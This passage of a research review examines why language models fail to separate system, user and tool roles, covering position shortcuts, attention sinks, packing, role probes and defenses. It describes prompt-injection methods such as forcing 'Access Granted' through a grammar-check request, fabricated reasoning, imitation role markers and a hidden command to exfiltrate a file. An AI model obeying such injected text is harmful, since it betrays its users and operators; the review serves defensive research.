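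The older comparisons can't show how packing affects roles, because their benchmarks don't test role separation. IFEval's instructions, for example, all come from the user, so a model that gave system and user messages the same authority could still get a perfect score. The training data in *Packing Analysis* also wouldn't have helped much with this distinction, since the paper describes it as question-and-answer pairs tagged only as user and assistant.

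A simpler test can also fail to reveal that a model has lost an ability. With no examples in the prompt, the unmasked census model was only two points less accurate than the masked one. The 15-point gap appeared only when the prompt contained earlier exchanges. A loss of role separation could also go unnoticed until a test put conflicting instructions in different roles.

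## Position in the sequence as a sign of authority

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang and colleagues tested models with conflicting text in different roles. They first tested whether existing defenses teach models to distinguish roles at all. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modeled on the instruction hierarchy and gave it system messages with restrictions, such as a financial adviser that must decline to recommend specific investments. They then added a sentence to either the user's message or the system message, telling the model to ignore those restrictions.

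A model that distinguishes roles should refuse when the sentence comes from the user and usually comply when it comes from the system. The original model refused 100% of the time in the user case and 74% in the system case. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% and 99.2%, respectively. Fine-tuning had taught it to react to the sentence wherever it appeared, so its responses depended less on roles than before.

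### Two shortcuts

Wang and colleagues trained only on harmless examples and kept the attacks for testing, to keep a model from passing by recognizing attacks. They used about 2,300 examples with 50 different system instructions. Each user message could be read either as material to work on or as a request. In one example, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the user's question.

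In the tests, the system message sets up a password check. The attacks, taken from online games, are attempts to extract the system message or force the reply "Access Granted" without the password. The table shows the share of attacks that Llama 3 8B resisted.

| Training | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust extraction | TensorTrust hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
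| After fine-tuning | 90% | 86% | 33% | 33% |
| With swapped examples added | 94% | 94% | 96% | 72% |

The scores in the middle row improved, but the model still failed against some simple attacks. In one, the user asked it to check the grammar of the sentence "Access Granted" and to output only the sentence if it was correct, and the model output "Access Granted". Grammar checking resembled the tasks in its training data, which had always come from the system. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples, the replies hardly changed. The model was identifying the instruction mainly by the type of task rather than by the role tag.

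Adding swapped examples to the training data, with replies that still followed the system message, produced the scores in the last row. But the improved model again followed the user's attacks if general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the password instruction. The same sentences did much less harm when they came after the instruction, although they were in the same system message under the same tag.

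Wang and colleagues suspected that the model was using closeness to the start of the text as a sign of authority. They tested this with a simpler attack. The system message asks whether the user's text contains a password, to be answered "Yes" or "No", and the user's text tries to make the reply begin with another word, such as "apple". The researchers could then compare the model's scores for the three words directly. They moved the instruction away from the start in three ways:

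| Change before the instruction | Adds meaning | Adds tokens | Raises position numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sentences | yes | yes | yes |
| "Empty" tokens, such as line breaks | no | yes | yes |
| A jump in the position numbers | no | no | yes |

The model resisted every attack when nothing was inserted. It resisted fewer than half after the first general sentences were added, and its resistance fell gradually with further sentences. The model also treated the system's text less as an instruction as empty tokens or shifted position numbers increased the distance.

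The shifted position numbers are the strongest evidence because they leave the text unchanged. Llama 3 uses rotary position encoding, which captures only the distances between tokens, so the shift presumably worked by increasing the distance between the instruction and the opening tokens. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model gives special authority to whatever is closest to the start and treats everything after it as equal. If so, "You are an AI assistant" gets that authority even though it has nothing to do with passwords, and the password instruction has no more authority than the user's attack.

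Training on examples with sentences inserted before the instruction reduced the problem. The model could evidently learn a better rule, but it didn't need one for the original examples, where the instruction always came at the start.

### A gap between system and user text

Instead of patching one shortcut after another, Wang and colleagues tried to make the difference between roles easier to detect. Their method leaves a gap in the position numbers. If the last system token has number k, the first user token gets

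k + 1 + d

and the numbers run on normally within each message. With d = 512, the word "hello" in the cat conversation would move from position 14 to position 526. The researchers chose d by validation loss, which gave 512 for Llama 3 8B and 256 for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with fine-tuning that also retrained the embeddings of the delimiters, the special tokens around each role's name. All the models in this table were trained on the original examples, without the swapped ones.

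| Attack resisted | Llama, ordinary | Llama, delimiters | Llama, gap | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, delimiters | Gemma, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90% | 93% | 85% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86% | 89% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TensorTrust extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 33% | 32% | 37% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped most against extraction. It helped less against hijacking, where Llama's gain of 4 points is barely more than chance would produce with 500 attacks. Retraining the delimiters never helped by more than 5 points. For Llama, the swapped examples helped more than the gap, raising resistance to extraction to 96% and to hijacking to 72%. Models trained with both the swapped examples and the gap were more robust to inserted sentences than models without the gap. In ordinary use, the method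 reduced Llama's accuracy at checking passwords only slightly, from 98% to 96 or 97%.

The gap may work by making the position shortcut more reliable, and these results don't show that it teaches a model to read role tags. In short training examples, user text normally begins a few dozen tokens from the start. With the gap, it always begins hundreds of positions away, so distance alone separates the roles more cleanly. This could still be a useful defense, because the software sets the position numbers and an attacker can't change them.

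The method might fail, however, on a system message longer than about 500 tokens, because its later parts would lie at distances that only user text had occupied in training. The tests also used only one system message and one user message. A real conversation has many turns, and the method would need a rule for numbering each of them.

### When system text stops registering as system text

Ye and colleagues looked for the position cue in the internal activations of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They used a role probe, which estimates from those activations how likely each token is to be system text. They removed the role tags from 200 conversations and shuffled the turns, then inserted the model's usual system message, correctly tagged, at token 100.

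The probe's estimate was close to 100% for untagged text at the very beginning, then fell almost steadily. The tagged system message, which began at token 100, scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. If the tags determined the model's internal representation of roles, the estimate should have jumped at that token. Even when the system message was in its usual place at the start, the estimate dropped quickly from one token to the next. Ye and colleagues offer this drop as the reason system messages lose priority as they get longer.

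The finding comes from a single model, and Ye and colleagues caution that developers train system messages in very different ways. If the system message always comes first in training, a model can largely identify it by position rather than by its tag. The probe did not learn to associate position with the system role, because its training data put the same text at the same positions under every tag. But a model represents early tokens differently from later ones in several ways, and some of those differences might happen to overlap with the system signal.

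A behavioral test makes a coincidence less likely. Ye and colleagues gave the model 160 prompts in which the system and user messages conflicted, then used the probe's readings to predict when the model would follow the user's instruction instead of the system's. They scored each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

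| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ratio of the system reading to the user reading | 0.74 |
| Average size of the activations | 0.60 |
| Number of tokens | 0.59 |
| Shuffled labels, as a control | 0.52 |

The ratio is a useful but far from complete predictor. The low score for token count isn't evidence against the position cue, because if the system message came first in all of these prompts, as it normally does, its distance from the start hardly varied.

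A common alternative explanation is recency, meaning that the user's message has more influence because it is closer to the reply. Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *IHDec* by moving the system message to the end of the prompt, right before the reply. They measured a role's influence by removing its text and recording how much the probabilities for the reply's first token changed. If recency were the explanation, the system message should have had the most influence after the move, but in the cases where the model broke the hierarchy, the lower-ranking text still had more.

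Liu and colleagues conclude that influence depends on role, not position. Their result is evidence against a recency effect, but moving the system message to the end also puts the user's text at the start. If text gains authority from being near the start, the move would shift authority from the system message to the user's text and produce the same result. Putting neutral text first in both arrangements would separate the two explanations.

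Other things besides position also change as a conversation grows. Liu and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned to follow the hierarchy and found that it followed the system message more often when they replaced the assistant's earlier replies with a neutral sentence. Those replies had apparently given the model examples of doing what the user wanted.

### Attention sinks

Wang and colleagues guess that pretrained models are good at marking the start of a text because the first token is usually an attention sink, while chat template delimiters are too rare in pretraining data to produce an equally strong signal.

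Sinks arise because attention weights have to add up to one, so an attention head's weight must go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token attracts high scores but passes on very little information, so spare attention can go there with little effect. When they replaced ordinary attention with a version whose weights don't have to add up to one, the sinks disappeared.

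*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention sinks are useful because they keep a deep model from blending its tokens together. For example, one head in Google's Gemma 7B responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token, which barely changes the current token's representation. In a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, nearly 80% of all attention goes to the start token.

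Both groups measure sinks by the sink rate, which is the share of heads in which the first token receives more than 30% of the attention on average. Gu and colleagues report a rate of 99.0% for Llama 3 8B before chat fine-tuning and 98.9% after. Sinks therefore come from pretraining, and fine-tuning on conversations can leave them almost unchanged.

A model can tell which token is first even without position numbers. The first token can attend only to itself, whereas every later token averages over several. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, work out the effect with a simplified model in which the vectors being averaged all have length one and share a common direction to a degree α. The expected squared length of the average is then

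α² + (1 − α²) Σᵢ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the attention weight on token i. For the first token the sum is 1, so the result is 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, the sum is 1/n. If α² is 0.3, the result falls to 0.65 at the second token, 0.37 at the tenth and 0.31 at the hundredth. Later layers detect the unusually long vector at the first token and amplify it, which produces the sink.

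Measurements of Llama 3.1 8B show the same curve. Without a start token, the average length in the first layer was 0.87 at the first token, 0.66 eight tokens later and 0.59 after 64, so three quarters of the drop came in the first eight steps. This early drop could help explain why the first inserted sentences caused most of the damage in Wang and colleagues' test. It can't explain the effect of the shifted position numbers, because they add nothing to the average. The models must therefore also use the distance to the opening tokens.

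An attention sink is a single token with almost no content, so it differs from the position shortcut, which gives authority to a whole instruction. At most, the sink gives the model a fixed point from which to measure distance. Nobody appears to have removed a model's sinks and tested whether it still favors early instructions.

Gpt-oss models have a learned parameter in each head to absorb spare attention that might otherwise go to the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a trial of the same design in another model. The parameter took over as the sink in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in several others.

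### How packing changes the sink

Barbero and colleagues tested several kinds of packing on models with 120 million parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. Some models had a start token before every document. Others had only one, fixed at the beginning of each sequence, and tokens in every document could attend to it even with a boundary mask.

| Training | Start token in the test | Sink rate | Loss |
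|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, no start token | no | 65% | 2.70 |
| Mask, no start token | no | 28% | 2.67 |
| Mask, start token before each document | yes | 83% | 2.67 |
| | no | 50% | 2.68 |
| No mask, fixed start token | yes | 91% | 2.69 |
| | no | 0% | 7.56 |
| Mask, fixed start token | yes | 91% | 2.67 |
| | no | 0% | 7.78 |

Models with a fixed start token came to depend on it. Without it, they lost their attention sinks and could barely predict text. The other models could use whatever token came first as a sink.

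Among the models without a start token, the mask cut the sink rate by more than half. This is surprising, because a boundary mask stops the first token of every document from attending to any earlier token, which should make sinks easy to form. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the same block to a token near the beginning of a sequence in Llama 2 7B, without retraining the model, and that token immediately became a new sink.

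Shorter contexts are a likely reason for the lower rate. With a mask, the context is never longer than one document, and Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in models trained on sequences of 128 tokens. The gap might also close with more training. In a billion-parameter model that Peng and colleagues trained without a start token, the sink rate rose from 10% after 20 billion tokens to 80% after 100 billion.

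The lower rate also makes it more plausible that the masked model scored well on the earlier distraction tests because its sink was weaker, not because it was better at ignoring unrelated text.

The mask also forces each conversation's sink to be within that conversation. Without a mask, the sink tends to stay on the first token of the whole sequence. Gu and colleagues found that even in models whose attention reached back only a limited distance, the first token in the sequence was a sink, but the first token within reach usually was not. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that a fixed token inserted during pretraining could take over the sink only if it was within about 16 tokens of the start. A conversation late in an unmasked pack would therefore probably have its sink thousands of tokens away, in a different conversation.

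### Where system messages fall in a pack

Suppose every chat has 500 tokens, the first 50 of which are the system message, and a sequence holds 8,192 tokens. Sixteen whole chats fit, with 192 tokens of padding at the end. The system messages begin after 0, 500, 1,000 and so on up to 7,500 tokens.

With a boundary mask, each of the sixteen system messages is the earliest text its conversation can attend to; without the mask, this is true only of the system message that opens the sequence. It is even rarer with concatenate-and-cut, because a system message can begin at any of the 8,192 positions.

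| Packing | System messages with no visible text before them | Average visible text before a system message |
|---|---|---|
| One chat per sequence | all | none |
| Whole chats with a mask | 16 of 16 | none |
| Whole chats without a mask | 1 of 16 | 3,750 tokens |
| Concatenate-and-cut without a mask | about 1 in 8,192 | about 4,100 tokens |

Suppose a model treats the first 50 tokens it can attend to as system text and ignores the role tags. With a mask and whole chats, this rule identifies all 800 system tokens in the pack and mislabels no other tokens. Without a mask, it identifies only 50 of them. A model trained with the mask could therefore identify system text by position alone, while one trained without it would need another cue.

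Leaving out the mask might help role separation in this respect, but it would also expose each chat to other chats' system messages, so the overall effect could go either way. The model also would not have to rely on the role tags, because it could use a token's distance from the last end-of-text token, which is the same shortcut with a different starting point.

The example also assumes that every chat has a system message. If half of them open with the user's message instead, the first 50 visible tokens are system text only half the time, and the rule fails even with a mask. Concatenate-and-cut with a mask would break the rule less often, because each sequence would contain only about one piece that starts mid-chat, and roughly 94% of the pieces would still open with a system message. A developer who wants to weaken the shortcut could keep the mask and vary what comes first in the training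 chats.

### Fine-tuning or pretraining

Wang and colleagues almost certainly did not pack their fine-tuning data. They report a batch size of two and never mention packing. They trained Gemma on the dataset with swapped examples for 2,000 steps, or 4,000 sequences, making at most one pass through the data. If swapping roughly doubled the original 2,300 examples to about 4,600, nearly every example had a sequence to itself.

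Models can therefore learn the position shortcut even when fine-tuning doesn't use packing. Training on one example per sequence is equivalent to packing with a working boundary mask, so a model trained on masked packs of the same examples should learn the same shortcut. The experiment doesn't show what a model would have learned from unmasked packs.

Pretraining could still have contributed, and so could the chat training Meta and Google had already given these models. Gemma is the more informative case because its chat template had no system role until Wang and colleagues added one, so Google's chat training can't have taught it where system messages go. Gemma still developed the shortcut, so either the new examples were enough to teach it, or Gemma already gave extra weight to the start of a text.

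Pretraining could produce such a tendency because the start of a document, such as a title or an opening instruction, often governs the rest. When pretraining uses a boundary mask, as Llama 3's did, that opening is also always the first text the model can attend to. In a forum comment, charlescye, an author of *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, suspects that models inherit much of their behavior around roles from pretraining, and that later training would have difficulty overriding it. This is a conjecture. A direct test would give the 2,300 examples to two base models that differ only in whether their pretraining used a mask, then shift the position numbers and compare how quickly each stops following the system message.

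## How models represent who is speaking

Position and writing style are both cues that can take the place of a role tag. To compare such cues with the tags, Ye and colleagues built role probes, which identify the role a model internally assigns to each token. Their result on system messages and position also came from these probes.

### How a role probe works

Each layer of a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from these numbers while the model stays unchanged.

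In ordinary chats, text with a user tag also tends to sound like a question or a request. A role probe trained on these chats, with the tags as labels, could score very well just by recognizing questions, and researchers couldn't tell from its score what the tag contributes.

Ye and colleagues avoided this by keeping the content constant. For each model, they took 250 web passages of up to 1,024 tokens and made five copies of each, tagged as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. They ran the model on all the copies and recorded the activations at each layer, leaving out the tokens of the tags themselves. For each layer, they then fitted a logistic regression, which gives role r the probability

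P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σ_q exp(w_q · h + b_q)

where h is the token's activations, wᵣ and bᵣ are the numbers fitted for role r, and the sum runs over all the roles. The five copies of a passage contain the same words, so the probe can distinguish them only by what the tags do to the activations.

In many templates, the assistant's answer follows a block of reasoning, so it starts later than other text. To keep the positions equal, the researchers put random filler in that block and matching filler in front of the other copies.

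They then tested the probes on real chats, which were not in their training data. In a correctly tagged chat about growing tomatoes, the probe for gpt-oss-20b assigned an average probability of being reasoning of 85% to the model's reasoning, 3% to the user's text and 5% to the assistant's answers.

### Style against tags

When Ye and colleagues removed every tag from the tomato chat, the reasoning text still scored 83% as reasoning. When they put the whole chat inside user tags, that text scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

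They repeated the test with 200 conversations and four models, this time putting all the text inside tool tags, which is where injected text usually reaches an agent. The table gives the average probabilities for text that users had written. If the tags determined the role, the third column would be near zero and the last near 100%.

| Model | Read as user text, in user tags | Read as user text, in tool tags | Read as tool text, in tool tags |
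|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 points. It affected the assistant's text even less. That text still scored 85 to 98% as assistant text inside tool tags.

Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style activate the same internal feature, and that style activates it more strongly. Some readers objected that the probes might only detect text that sounds like a user or like reasoning. But the content was held constant, so the probes had no differences in style to learn from, which largely answers the objection. The probes' response to untagged text is good evidence that the model's representations of style and tags overlap.

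The claim that style overrides the tag needs more care. Suppose a tag shifts a token's activations by t and the style shifts them by s. The part of the probe's score for role r that depends on them is

wᵣ · t + wᵣ · s

and a large second term can swamp the first. The model could still keep a clean record of the tag in another direction, where style has no effect. A linear probe trained on neutral text has no reason to prefer that direction. The experiment therefore shows that the probe's reading mostly follows style, which is weaker than showing that the model has lost the tag.

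The test also included a whole conversation inside a single tool result. A model reading a transcript on a web page has to keep track of who is speaking in it, so a high user reading might mean that a user is speaking in the transcript, not that the model's own user is speaking to it. Only the model's behavior can show whether it confuses the two.

### Fake structure

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested models' behavior by asking them whether a given snippet came from a tool result. In one condition, a single message contained several real messages with different roles, so the content was misleading. In the other, the messages contained random web text, which gave no clue to the speaker, and some of it was enclosed in imitation role markers.

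The imitations reached the models as ordinary tokens, so a model could identify every role correctly by finding the last genuine special token and reading the role word after it. A two-layer transformer can carry out this rule. Yet fake structure and misleading content both often caused the models to misidentify roles. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never made errors on misleading content but failed on fake structure, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made errors more often on content.

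This qualifies Ye and colleagues' emphasis on style. In their own agent experiments, an explicit claim about who is speaking could also shift the probe's reading, so style is better understood as one of several cues an attacker can imitate.

Edelman and colleagues then combined fake content with fake structure in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for testing attacks on agents. They compared how often a model carried out a request when it was hidden in a tool result and when it came from the real user. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the hidden requests and 28.6% of the real ones, so the hidden requests had essentially the same authority as the user's. Among the six models, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest ratio of the hidden-request rate to the real-request rate, at 63%. The attacker could insert any text without filtering, which some real tools would prevent.

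### Does confusion predict successful attacks?

Ye and colleagues first tested attacks that put fabricated reasoning in a user's message. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave this text an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's own reasoning. The researchers then had another model rewrite the fabricated reasoning in ordinary prose with the same argument. The score fell to 29%, and the attacks' average success rate across the models tested fell from 61% to 10%. Across 626 attempts in both styles, the attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest reasoning scores and 90% of the time in the group with the highest.

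The second test is closer to ordinary prompt injection. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to send out a private file. The researchers kept the command the same but varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which attributed it to a particular source. They sampled 1,000 trials and recorded how strongly the probe classified the command as user text. The attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest scores to 70% in the group with the highest.

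Perhaps some framings just make better attacks, and also happen to sound more like a user. To check, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that included the role each framing claimed. For framings that claimed the assistant as the source, the fitted log-odds of success were

−2.16 + 6.01 × U

where U is the user reading on a scale from 0 to 1. A rise in U from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore raises the predicted success rate from 17% to 41%. The coefficient was more than four times its standard error, even after allowing for repeated use of the same framings. The reading therefore carries information beyond the role that the framing claims.

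Ye and colleagues describe role confusion as both a predictor and a cause of success. Their rewriting experiment shows that changing style affects success. It doesn't show that this happens by changing the feature the probe measures, because a change in style alters many activations at once.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. The four probed models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the link to attack success was measured on the smallest.

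*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) extends it to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Gupta and Tembey used AUC, where 0.5 means guessing, to measure how well an adapted role probe separated 2,000 injected prompts from 1,000 harmless ones.

| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
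|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Shift of attention away from the real task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

As Ye and colleagues' account would predict, the probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones, though the difference was small for Gemma. A direct measure of attention did better on successful attacks. The study isn't a replication, because it measured how much the injected text resembled system text, and it placed the external content inside the user's turn, so there was no tool tag for the text to conflict with.

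Edelman and colleagues trained role probes on whole fake conversations made of random tokens, rather than on single messages as Ye and colleagues did. This change made the probes much better at detecting injections. They separated clean tool results from successful injections almost perfectly, even though their training data contained no attacks. Because the software has a record of every message's true role, it can flag any message that the probe classifies differently. This is strong evidence that successful impersonation is accompanied by role confusion that a probe can detect, but it doesn't show which internal signal determines the model's behavior.

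### Editing the signal

Changing the activations while leaving the text alone tests cause more directly. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) does this with a different notion of role. The same command appeared in a user message either as an instruction to carry out or as part of a note to summarize. A probe could distinguish the two in Qwen 2.5 7B with an AUC of 0.92, even when quotation marks suggested the wrong answer. The researchers then calculated the average difference in activations between instructions and data to get a direction for editing the activations.

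In a simple task, the model had to choose between a weather tool and a calculator. Copying only the coordinate along this direction from one prompt to the other changed the choice in 82 to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22, but never at layers 8 to 16. A probe could read the role at earlier layers than those where editing it had a strong effect. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a similar gap in Qwen3-4B, where a probe detected attacks in early layers but edits had a negligible effect on compliance before layer 19.

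The tool-choice result is less informative about roles than it looks. The weather and calculator prompts were both genuine requests that the model should obey, so the direction must also carry information about which action comes next.

On simulated attacks through Slack messages, editing along the role direction left the success rate close to its original 34.6%. Editing along a direction calculated from successful and failed attacks lowered it to 21.2%. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with success falling from 32.5% to 31.6% along the role direction and to 19.5% along the second direction.

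These results give less reason to infer that a direction causes a model's behavior just because a probe can use it to predict that behavior. They don't refute Ye and colleagues' findings, because Yu and colleagues distinguished instructions from data within one kind of message, while Ye and colleagues trained their probes on the tags of different messages. An equivalent test would take the direction those probes found and edit it during real attacks.

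### How models mark their own messages

The best evidence that a role tag can change behavior through internal activations comes from *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied the boundary between speakers rather than between documents. The study tested whether 25 open-weight models distinguish their own earlier messages from other people's by placing the same neutral description in an assistant, user or system message. No model had written the description, so "own" means only that the template assigned the text to the assistant.

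Let D_US be the distance between the activations for the user and system versions, and define D_AU and D_AS in the same way for the assistant version. The study calculates

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

A small R_A means that the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version is far from both. If the distance between the user and system versions is 1 and the other two distances are each 4, R_A is 0.25. The researchers calculated the same ratio for the other two roles. They counted a layer as marking the model's own messages if R_A was the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80% of 75 test texts. They said a model had a "self-index" if any layer after the first third met this criterion.

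Thirteen models had a self-index. Seven of them also recognized their own messages when asked who wrote them, and no model did so without the index. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of that pattern would be

C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

However, the threshold for recognition was low. A model passed if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for its own messages than for others, and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passed even though it gave that answer for only about a quarter of its own messages.

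The researchers also edited the mark by giving an assistant message the values that the same text had as a user message, along eight directions in each layer. The rate of "you" fell to 7% or less in all seven setups. The reverse edit made models claim user messages as their own, though the size of the effect varied widely. Edits along random directions had much less effect.

The edits also worked in a number-guessing game in which the model was never asked who wrote a message. The writer of one message said they had chosen the secret number, so the model's correct role depended on whether it had written that message. Removing the mark from gpt-oss-20b's own message cut the share of games in which the model acted as the chooser by 53 percentage points. Adding the mark to a user's message raised that share by 56 points. The effect was weaker in some other models, and Qwen3.8-27B kept acting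 as the chooser after the removal unless it reasoned first.

Token position doesn't explain the self-index. Some templates add extra tokens to assistant messages, which shifts later tokens to higher positions. When the researchers numbered the later tokens as though the extra ones were absent, Qwen3.8-27B kept its self-index at every layer and answered "you" just as often.

The extra tokens mattered more. The Qwen template normally puts an empty reasoning block in earlier assistant messages. When this block was removed and reasoning was turned off, the probability of "you" fell from 79% to 10%. In that mode, the model had apparently relied on the empty block more than on the word "assistant". With reasoning on, it still attributed 63% of its own messages to itself without the block.

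### Where the two studies disagree

Ye and colleagues found that tags barely affected how a model represented who was speaking, whereas Li and colleagues found that tags alone could change what some models did. The results differ mostly because of the text each study used. Li and colleagues used descriptions with no instructions and no "I" or "you", so the style never contradicted the tag, while Ye and colleagues used text whose style did contradict it.

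Both studies include gpt-oss-20b. It recognized its own messages when their style was neutral, but registered reasoning-like text as reasoning even inside user tags. Most likely, the model can use the tag but often gives more weight to other cues. A direct test would repeat the guessing game with user messages written in the model's own style.

The findings are harder to reconcile on how common a usable role signal is. Twelve of the 25 models had no self-index, although all of them had learned a chat template. A probe might still distinguish all three roles in these models, because a model fails the test if its assistant messages are no further from user and system messages than those are from each other. Li and colleagues didn't test tool messages, where role confusion matters most for agents.

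Li and colleagues found a self-index in Qwen3.8-27B but not in Qwen3.5-27B or Qwen3.6-27B, which have the same architecture, so the difference may come from training. They conjecture that the index forms when training rewards a model for distinguishing its own records from everything else, as reinforcement learning on agent tasks might. Charlescye instead suggests that models inherit much of their role behavior from pretraining. Both could be right if pretraining teaches the stylistic cues and later training adds a weaker signal based on the tags. Neither study compared checkpoints from before and after chat training.

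### Giving every token a role

A tag appears once, at the start of a message, and the model has to carry its meaning forward. Instructional segment embedding (ISE) instead adds a learned role vector to every token:

final embedding of token t = ordinary embedding of the token + vector for its role

The word "send" then enters the model as a slightly different vector in a web page than in a user's request. Because the software assigns the role, a fake role marker inside a web page gets the web page's vector, like the rest of the page. ASIDE, a related method from 2025, rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, so the embedding of "send" as data is perpendicular to its embedding as an instruction.

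Wu and colleagues, who introduced ISE in 2024, reported that it raised accuracy under attack by an average of up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another. These gains are useful but fall far short of completely separating roles. Edelman and colleagues point out that the experiments on role embeddings, like those on gaps in position numbers, didn't include attacks with imitation markers.

Later work combines role vectors with other changes. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds a second set of learned vectors, one for each role, to represent whole segments as well as single tokens. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds both ISE vectors and new markers for five levels of authority to Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors start close to zero, so they barely affect the model's existing behavior at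 first.

An objection to all such methods is that supplying a reliable signal doesn't make a model use it. Suppose a simple classifier must decide whether text comes from a user or a tool. Style gives it an input of +3 for user-like text and −3 for tool-like text, while the role vector gives +1 or −1. In ordinary training data, the two always agree. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them in the ratio 3 to 1, because each weight changes in proportion to its input. When the two inputs later conflict, the classifier follows style even though the role vector has always been correct, because style contributes 3 × 3 = 9 units and the role vector only 1 × 1 = 1.

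There are two ways to change this. One is to increase the role input to 4, which would outweigh style by 16 to 9. Stronger embeddings are meant to have roughly this effect. The other is to train on examples in which style and role disagree and the role is right. With enough of this training, the classifier would learn to ignore style even if the role input stayed small. A model that relied heavily on style after pretraining would need an even larger role input or more of this training.

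### Masks that follow the messages

Attention masks can also build message boundaries into a model. Katz, Ringel and colleagues (2024), in *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs*, let each token of the prompt attend to its whole message, including the words that come later. With S(i) for the message that token i belongs to, the mask is

M(i, j) = 1 if j ≤ i or S(i) = S(j)

M(i, j) = 0 otherwise

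Unlike a boundary mask between packed conversations, which removes connections between tokens, this mask adds them. In the five tokens of "You are a cat.", it adds ten pairs in which a token attends to a later one, so "You" can attend to "cat". The model still generates its reply with ordinary causal attention.

Katz and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on 170,000 reasoning examples with each kind of mask. The new mask raised every model's average score on eight commonsense benchmarks. Llama 3 8B rose from 84.0% to 85.8%, and Qwen 2.5 3B rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Four of the seven models did worse with the new mask on one benchmark, where they had to pick the best ending to a story.

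These gains are probably weak evidence about how models represent roles. The mask marks which tokens belong together but not who wrote them, and user text can still attend to the system message. The model can look ahead within a question, which is enough to explain the better answers. Katz and colleagues' benchmarks contain no conflicting instructions that would test role separation.

### Are the tags too weak?

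The tags are strong enough in the activations for a simple classifier to detect, and in some models they affect behavior when nothing contradicts them. Retraining the markers' embeddings had little effect in the earlier experiments on position. The larger problem seems to be that ordinary training rarely requires a model to prefer the tag over other cues.

A small-scale experiment by Edelman and colleagues supports this. They trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations, first mostly without role markers, as a stand-in for pretraining, and then with genuine special tokens. The trained model identified roles almost perfectly on clean data, but it attended to the content and largely ignored the markers. Further training on attacks with misleading content made it attend to structure, but it then became vulnerable to imitation markers, because its training had never required it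 to distinguish them from real ones.

The same weakness appeared when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B. Training against misleading content taught the model to resist new examples of that kind, but it remained completely vulnerable to imitations of its own template. Training against imitation markers removed that vulnerability but gave no protection against misleading content. Training on examples in which style and tag disagree is therefore not enough if the model can get them right by relying on anything that looks like a tag.

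## Whether packing can explain role failures

Nobody appears to have varied packing or masking and then measured how a model treats roles. The argument that packing causes role failures therefore depends on three claims: packing changes what a model can attend to, this changes how the model uses earlier text, and that change carries over to messages with different roles. Researchers have measured the first two effects, but the third is conjecture.

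Even for the second link, the effect isn't always in the same direction. *GenCLS++* (2025), a paper on training language models to classify text, compares no packing, unmasked packing and masked packing on seven datasets. On four of them, models trained with masked packing did better than those trained with unmasked packing when the prompt had no examples, but worse when it did. *GenCLS++* suggests that attending to neighboring samples gives a model practice at learning from examples. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern for toxic comments but the reverse for census records, where unmasked packing ruined accuracy when the prompt contained examples.

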